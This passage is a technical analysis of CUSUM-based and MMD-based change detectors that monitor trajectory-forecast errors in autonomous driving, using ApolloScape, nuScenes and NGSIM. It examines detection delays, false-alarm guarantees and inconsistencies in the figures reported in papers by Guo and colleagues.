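In normal driving, the average of $\ell$ is negative, so $W$ keeps falling back to zero. After the shift, the average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(g\,\|\,f)$, which is positive. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, derive the delay from Wald's identity: if a program adds up independent terms until some stopping rule applies, the average total equals the average term times the average number of terms. When the alarm sounds, the total is about $b$. The average number of steps $\tau$ therefore satisfies

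$$D(g\,\|\,f)\times\mathbb E[\tau]\approx b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb E[\tau]\approx\frac{b}{D(g\,\|\,f)} .$$

This is approximate because the last step usually takes $W$ slightly past $b$ and $W$ cannot fall below zero. The relative error shrinks as $b$ grows. In the invented example, the divergence is 0.5, so a threshold of 7 gives an average delay of about 14 steps.

The threshold also limits false alarms. Setting $b=\ln\gamma$ guarantees an average of at least $\gamma$ steps before a false alarm, according to *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024). A threshold of 7 therefore guarantees an average of about 1,100 steps, or nine minutes at ApolloScape's two frames a second. Guaranteeing 100 hours requires a threshold of 13.5. The increase is worthwhile because false alarms become several hundred times rarer while the delay only about doubles.

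If the errors are independent and the monitor knows $f$ and $g$ exactly, no rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that the worst case for CUSUM is a shift that begins when $W$ is zero. Guo and colleagues therefore measured delays with the shift at the start of each run, using 10,000 runs per method.

### Two divergences for the same case

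To illustrate CUSUM with a threshold of 7, Guo and colleagues altered the tracks in an ApolloScape sequence from step 490. GRIP++'s prediction errors rose, and CUSUM raised an alarm at step 504, 14 steps after the change.

Whether this delay is typical depends on the divergence between shifted and normal errors. For FQA on ApolloScape, with ADE as the error, the paper gives this divergence as 0.2026 in one table and 1.01 in another. The next table shows what each value implies for a threshold of 7, together with the value for GRIP++.

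| Forecaster | Divergence | Expected steps | Expected seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA, lower value | 0.2026 | 35 | 17 |
| FQA, higher value | 1.01 | 7 | 3.5 |
| GRIP++ | 1.98 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

The two FQA values can't both be right, and a single misprint would not explain the difference. The paper's figures for the average evidence per step in two simplified versions of CUSUM are also inconsistent (0.16 against 0.85, and 0.25 against 0.51).

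The divergence of 1.98 for GRIP++ predicts an alarm after three or four steps, but the alarm in the illustration comes after 14. The illustration may instead show the simplest version of CUSUM, which treats each distribution as one bell curve. For that version, the paper gives an average of 0.54 per step, which predicts an alarm after 13 steps.

### The wait for the outcome

Guo and colleagues compared three versions of CUSUM with two standard tests, setting the thresholds so that all five had the same average time to a false alarm. The Z-score test measures how far the latest error is from the average of recent ones. The chi-square test compares observed frequencies with expected ones over a window of recent steps.

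These delays are measured in samples from the first forecast that the shift affects. The monitor can't compute that forecast's ADE until the forecast window has passed, which takes three seconds on ApolloScape, so the last column adds this wait.

| Method | Delay (samples) | Time those samples span | Delay including the forecast window |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, both distributions known | 3 | 1.5 s | 4.5 s |
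| CUSUM, normal errors known, only mean and variance of shifted errors known | 5 | 2.5 s | 5.5 s |
| CUSUM, only mean and variance of both known | 8 | 4 s | 7 s |
| Z-score | 15 | 7.5 s | 10.5 s |
| Chi-square | 50 | 25 s | 28 s |

Even the fastest version takes 4.5 seconds to raise an alarm, and an ego vehicle moving at 10 metres per second covers 45 metres in that time. In the paper's opening example, a car enters an unfamiliar intersection and hands control to a person in time, but at that speed it would usually have left the intersection before the alarm. On nuScenes, where the forecasts run for six seconds, the same three samples would take 7.5 seconds.

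The two later papers by Guo and Su both leave this wait out of their detection delays. The Mode-Aware CUSUM paper states that the method needs no ground-truth labels and adds only one time step to the inherent detection delay. Nobody has to label anything, since the car's perception module supplies the positions, but the monitor still needs positions from the whole forecast window. The DC-MMD paper does acknowledge that errors become available only "as true trajectories are revealed".

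A monitor could shorten the wait by using only the first part of each forecast, since a position predicted half a second ahead can be checked half a second later. But early errors are small. In the earlier constant-velocity example, a 20 cm offset caused an error of 0.4 m at the first frame and 1.4 m at the sixth, so the first frame would be weaker evidence of a shift unless normal errors there were proportionally smaller. All three papers use errors over the whole window or at its end.

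The wait is also shorter when the shift is in how drivers behave, because forecasts made up to three seconds before the shift also begin to go wrong, and the monitor is about to score them. The wait is longest when the shift affects only the forecaster's input, as in the tests these papers ran.

The comparison also favours CUSUM because its fastest version is given the exact distribution of errors after the shift, which a real monitor could not have in advance. The Z-score test doesn't need that distribution, but it suits sudden spikes better than lasting shifts, because its moving average soon includes the shifted errors. The paper's claim of 95% faster detection roughly matches CUSUM's advantage over the chi-square test (94%), but its advantage over the Z-score test is 80%.

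### When the size of the shift is unknown

If $g$ is unknown, Guo and colleagues use the normal distribution moved up by a fixed amount $\kappa$, the smallest shift worth detecting:

$$\ell_t=\ln\frac{f(\varepsilon_t-\kappa)}{f(\varepsilon_t)} .$$

They prove that, as false alarms become rare, this rule's worst-case performance over all shifts of at least $\kappa$ is close to the best possible. The proof assumes that the errors are independent and that the shift moves the normal distribution without changing its shape, or is a mixture of such shifts.

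A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 shows why $\kappa$ should be small. If the true shift is $\eta$, the average evidence per step is

$$\kappa\eta-\frac{\kappa^2}{2}=\kappa\Big(\eta-\frac{\kappa}{2}\Big).$$

The average change per step is positive only if $\kappa$ is less than twice the true shift. In the paper's test, the true shift was 2.5, and the monitor detected it with $\kappa=1$ but failed with $\kappa=5$ and $\kappa=10$. The formula predicts these results, giving 2.0, 0 and −25 for the three cases. Detection is slower with $\kappa=1$ than with $\kappa$ set to the true shift, which would give 3.1 per step instead of 2.0, but with a threshold of 7 the delay only increases from 2.2 steps to 3.5.

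### Low-error and high-error modes

Ordinary driving can also produce long runs of large errors. Guo and Su call the low-error and high-error groups described earlier *modes*. The table gives the share of the high-error mode in normal driving.

| Forecaster | ApolloScape | nuScenes | NGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | 22.5% | 32.6% | 5.9% |
| FQA | 42.3% | 39.8% | 19.2% |

A CUSUM monitor that treats all normal errors as one distribution may raise a false alarm when a car spends a minute in difficult traffic. Mode-Aware CUSUM assigns the latest error to the mode it more probably came from and compares it with that mode's distribution of normal errors. It keeps a separate running sum and threshold for each mode.

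This also hides some shifts from the monitor. If a shift pushes every error into the range of the high-error mode, the monitor assigns each error to that mode, where it is normal, and collects almost no evidence. Ordinary CUSUM would detect the shift because the high-error mode, which normally accounts for 22.5% of steps for GRIP++ on ApolloScape, now accounts for all of them. If the two modes hardly overlap, its statistic grows by about $\ln(1/0.225)=1.5$ per step and reaches a threshold of 7 in about five steps. A lasting run of large errors is dangerous for a planner even if each error is normal for its mode.

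The formula for the threshold is also questionable. With $\sigma_m$ for the recent standard deviation of errors in mode $m$, it is

$$h_m=\frac{2}{(r_m\sigma_m)^2}\,\ln\frac{1-\beta_m}{\alpha_m},$$

where $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_m$ are target rates of false alarms and missed shifts, and $r_m$ is a tuning constant (0.5 for low errors and 0.3 for high ones). The logarithm on its own is a standard threshold for accumulated evidence. Guo and Su divide it by a divergence, which gives an expected number of steps, as $b/D$ does, and then compare the evidence with that number. If the errors in a mode spread twice as widely, the threshold falls to a quarter, so noisier errors make the alarm easier to trigger. The thresholds may still work well in practice, but no false-alarm guarantee follows from this formula. For guarantees, Guo and Su refer to their DC-MMD paper, whose theorems concern a different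 detector.

In simulated sequences of 3,000 steps, Mode-Aware CUSUM was faster than ordinary CUSUM, and the gain depended on how the modes switched.

| How the mode changes | Ordinary CUSUM (steps) | Mode-Aware CUSUM (steps) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely or never | 12.3 | 11.8 | 4% |
| At random at each step | 13.8 | 12.9 | 7% |
| With a probability that depends on the current mode | 18.7 | 11.2 | 40% |
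| In an arbitrary fixed pattern | 17.2 | 12.0 | 30% |

The paper reports the second reduction as 14.6%, but it is 6.5% when calculated from the paper's own delays. The monitor's delay was 8.2 steps with full information about the shifted errors, 9.1 with only their mean and variance, and 12.4 with neither. At ApolloScape's frame rate and with its forecast window, a delay of 12.4 steps would mean an alarm after 9.2 seconds.

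The monitor's false-alarm rate is unclear. In the simulations, the average time to a false alarm was more than 2,000 steps for every switching pattern. But for the tests with less knowledge, Guo and Su report a false-alarm rate of about 0.035. They define this rate as one divided by the average time to a false alarm, so the average time would be only about 29 steps, or about 15 seconds on ApolloScape.

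Mode-Aware CUSUM reached an AUROC of 93% for GRIP++ and 95% for FQA, compared with 87% and 89% for ordinary CUSUM. It also improved the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct, from 0.05 to 0.11 for GRIP++ and from 0.08 to 0.20 for FQA. Even so, most of its alarms would be false when shifts are as rare as in this test.

### Forecasts that overlap

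The guarantees for ordinary CUSUM assume independent errors, but successive forecasts of one vehicle overlap. On ApolloScape, two forecasts made half a second apart share five of their six future positions, so if one is badly wrong, the other probably is too.

Dependence between errors could greatly shorten the guaranteed time to a false alarm. Suppose, as an extreme case, that errors come in runs of six identical values. Each run then adds six times the evidence of a single error, which has the same effect as dividing the threshold by six. A threshold of 7 becomes about 1.2, and the guaranteed time falls from about 1,100 steps to about 19, or ten seconds. Real errors are less dependent than this, but the nine minutes calculated above are still not guaranteed on a real road.

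Xie and colleagues describe a standard remedy: replace $f(\varepsilon_t)$ and $g(\varepsilon_t)$ with the density of each error given all the earlier ones. Under some conditions, this keeps the delay proportional to the threshold. But it requires a model of how each error depends on the earlier ones, both in normal driving and after the shift.

### DC-MMD and pairs of errors

DC-MMD doesn't require knowing how errors behave after the shift. Guo and Su describe normal errors with a *hidden Markov model*, which switches between an unobserved low-error mode and an unobserved high-error mode with fixed probabilities. Each error depends only on the current mode.

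The detector looks at pairs of successive errors, because a shift can change their order without changing their sizes. For example, the sequences 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 contain the same values, but the pair (1, 1) occurs only in the first. The detector works as follows:

1. Collect pairs of successive errors from normal driving as a reference.
2. Divide the errors that arrive on the road into blocks of 50 and form the pairs in each block.
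3. Compute the distance $D$ between the pairs in the block and the reference pairs.
4. Update $W=\max(W+D-\zeta,\,0)$, where $\zeta$ is an allowance for chance differences.
5. Raise an alarm when $W$ exceeds the threshold.

The distance is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It uses a similarity $k$ that is 1 for two identical pairs and close to 0 for very different ones. If $X$ and $X'$ are random pairs from the block and $Y$ and $Y'$ are random pairs from the reference, then

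$$D^2=\mathbb E\,k(X,X')+\mathbb E\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(X,Y).$$

If the block resembles the reference, pairs are as similar across the two sets as within them, and $D$ is near zero.

The table shows AUROC for detecting altered sequences. The first two methods score one error at a time, while the others accumulate evidence.

| Method | NGSIM | nuScenes | ApolloScape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of a single error | 71% | 64% | 58% |
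| Mixture density of a single error | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| CUSUM with mixtures | 85% | 79% | 73% |
| Mode-Aware CUSUM | 88% | 82% | 77% |
| DC-MMD | 93% | 89% | 84% |

Accumulating evidence clearly helps, but when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of shifted cases, DC-MMD also flags 24% of normal cases on NGSIM, 31% on nuScenes and 39% on ApolloScape. The mixture density method uses the density model of Wiederer and colleagues but applies it to the errors instead of an encoder's output, so its result is little evidence about the original method. These scores also can't be compared with the 71% that a gradient score reached on Shifts, because that score was available before the outcome and the shift was a real change of city.

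Guo and Su prove that the average time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, and they give an upper bound on the detection delay. With blocks of 50, that bound is useful only if the distance between shifted and normal pairs exceeds about 0.25, out of a maximum of 1.41. They set $\zeta$ to the average distance of normal blocks, 0.05. If $\zeta$ equals that average, $W$ has zero drift in normal driving, rather than the downward drift they describe, and false alarms will be more common than an exponential guarantee suggests.

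The reported delays are also hard to reconcile with the method. It can raise an alarm only at the end of a block, so if a shift begins just as a block starts, the alarm comes about 50 steps later at the earliest. Yet Guo and Su report worst-case average delays of 17 to 21 steps. A footnote on computation mentions a sliding window, which could raise an alarm sooner, but the theorems concern separate blocks. On ApolloScape, including the forecast window, the alarm would come after 11.8 seconds with the reported delay of 17.5 steps, or after 28 seconds with a delay of 50 steps.

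In the test with an unknown shift, DC-MMD was no faster than CUSUM. It took 16.7 steps to detect the shift, while CUSUM with a fixed $\kappa$ of 2 took 16.4. Guo and Su point out that CUSUM does this well only if $\kappa$ suits the shift. When the errors had more extreme values than a normal distribution has, DC-MMD's delay grew by at most 18%, compared with 28% for Mode-Aware CUSUM.

The fitted model looks strange for dense city traffic. Guo and Su report that the mode switches with a probability of 0.15 to 0.32 per step on highways, but 0.87 to 0.91 at roundabouts, at junctions without signals and in areas with many pedestrians. At 0.9, the average stay in a mode is 1.1 steps, although the paper describes the high-error mode as lasting several steps. Even choosing the mode at random at each step would switch it at most half the time. Overlapping forecasts of one vehicle should have similar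 errors, so neighbouring values in these sequences may come from different vehicles or scenes.

### Planted shifts and real ones

In all three papers, the "shift" is the search-based alteration of vehicle tracks, switched on at a chosen step. Researchers therefore know exactly when the change occurs, which they need to know to measure detection delay and seldom know in real driving. But the search selects tracks that increase forecast error, which is also what the monitor measures, so the test gives the monitor close to the strongest signal it could get.

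The search also leaves the recorded outcomes unchanged, which can inflate the errors, as in the earlier tests. In a continuous recording, this also makes the sequence inconsistent, because the outcome of one forecast soon becomes part of the history used for the next.

The papers also report different errors for normal scenes. For GRIP++ on NGSIM, the average displacement error (ADE) in normal scenes is 4.35 m in the first paper, 7.29 m in the Mode-Aware CUSUM paper and 0.73 m in the DC-MMD paper. The second paper's NGSIM ADE figures are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published in 2022. In the DC-MMD paper, the alterations raise ADE by 142% to 153% for every forecaster and dataset, whereas the same kind of search raised it by 27% to 262% in the 2022 tests.

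Real shifts may be shorter than the planted ones, which continue until the alarm. If a car avoiding debris causes only four bad forecasts, and each adds about 1 to $W$, the sum rises to about 4 and then falls without reaching a threshold of 7. By then, the planner has already used all four forecasts.

Lasting shifts suit the method better, but they tend to raise errors less. In Shifts, moving from Moscow to Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv raised one forecaster's minADE by 31%, while the alterations raised FQA's ADE on ApolloScape by 165%. For bell curves of equal width, the divergence grows with the square of the difference between their means. If the higher of the two published divergences, 1.01, corresponds to the 165% rise, a 31% rise would have a divergence of about 0.036. Reaching a threshold of 7 would take about 200 steps, or 100 seconds at two frames a second, which is soon enough to recognise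 a new city but too late to catch the first bad forecasts there. With the lower divergence of 0.20, the delay would be nearly 1,000 steps. That is about as long as the guaranteed time to a false alarm, so an alarm would be weak evidence of a change.
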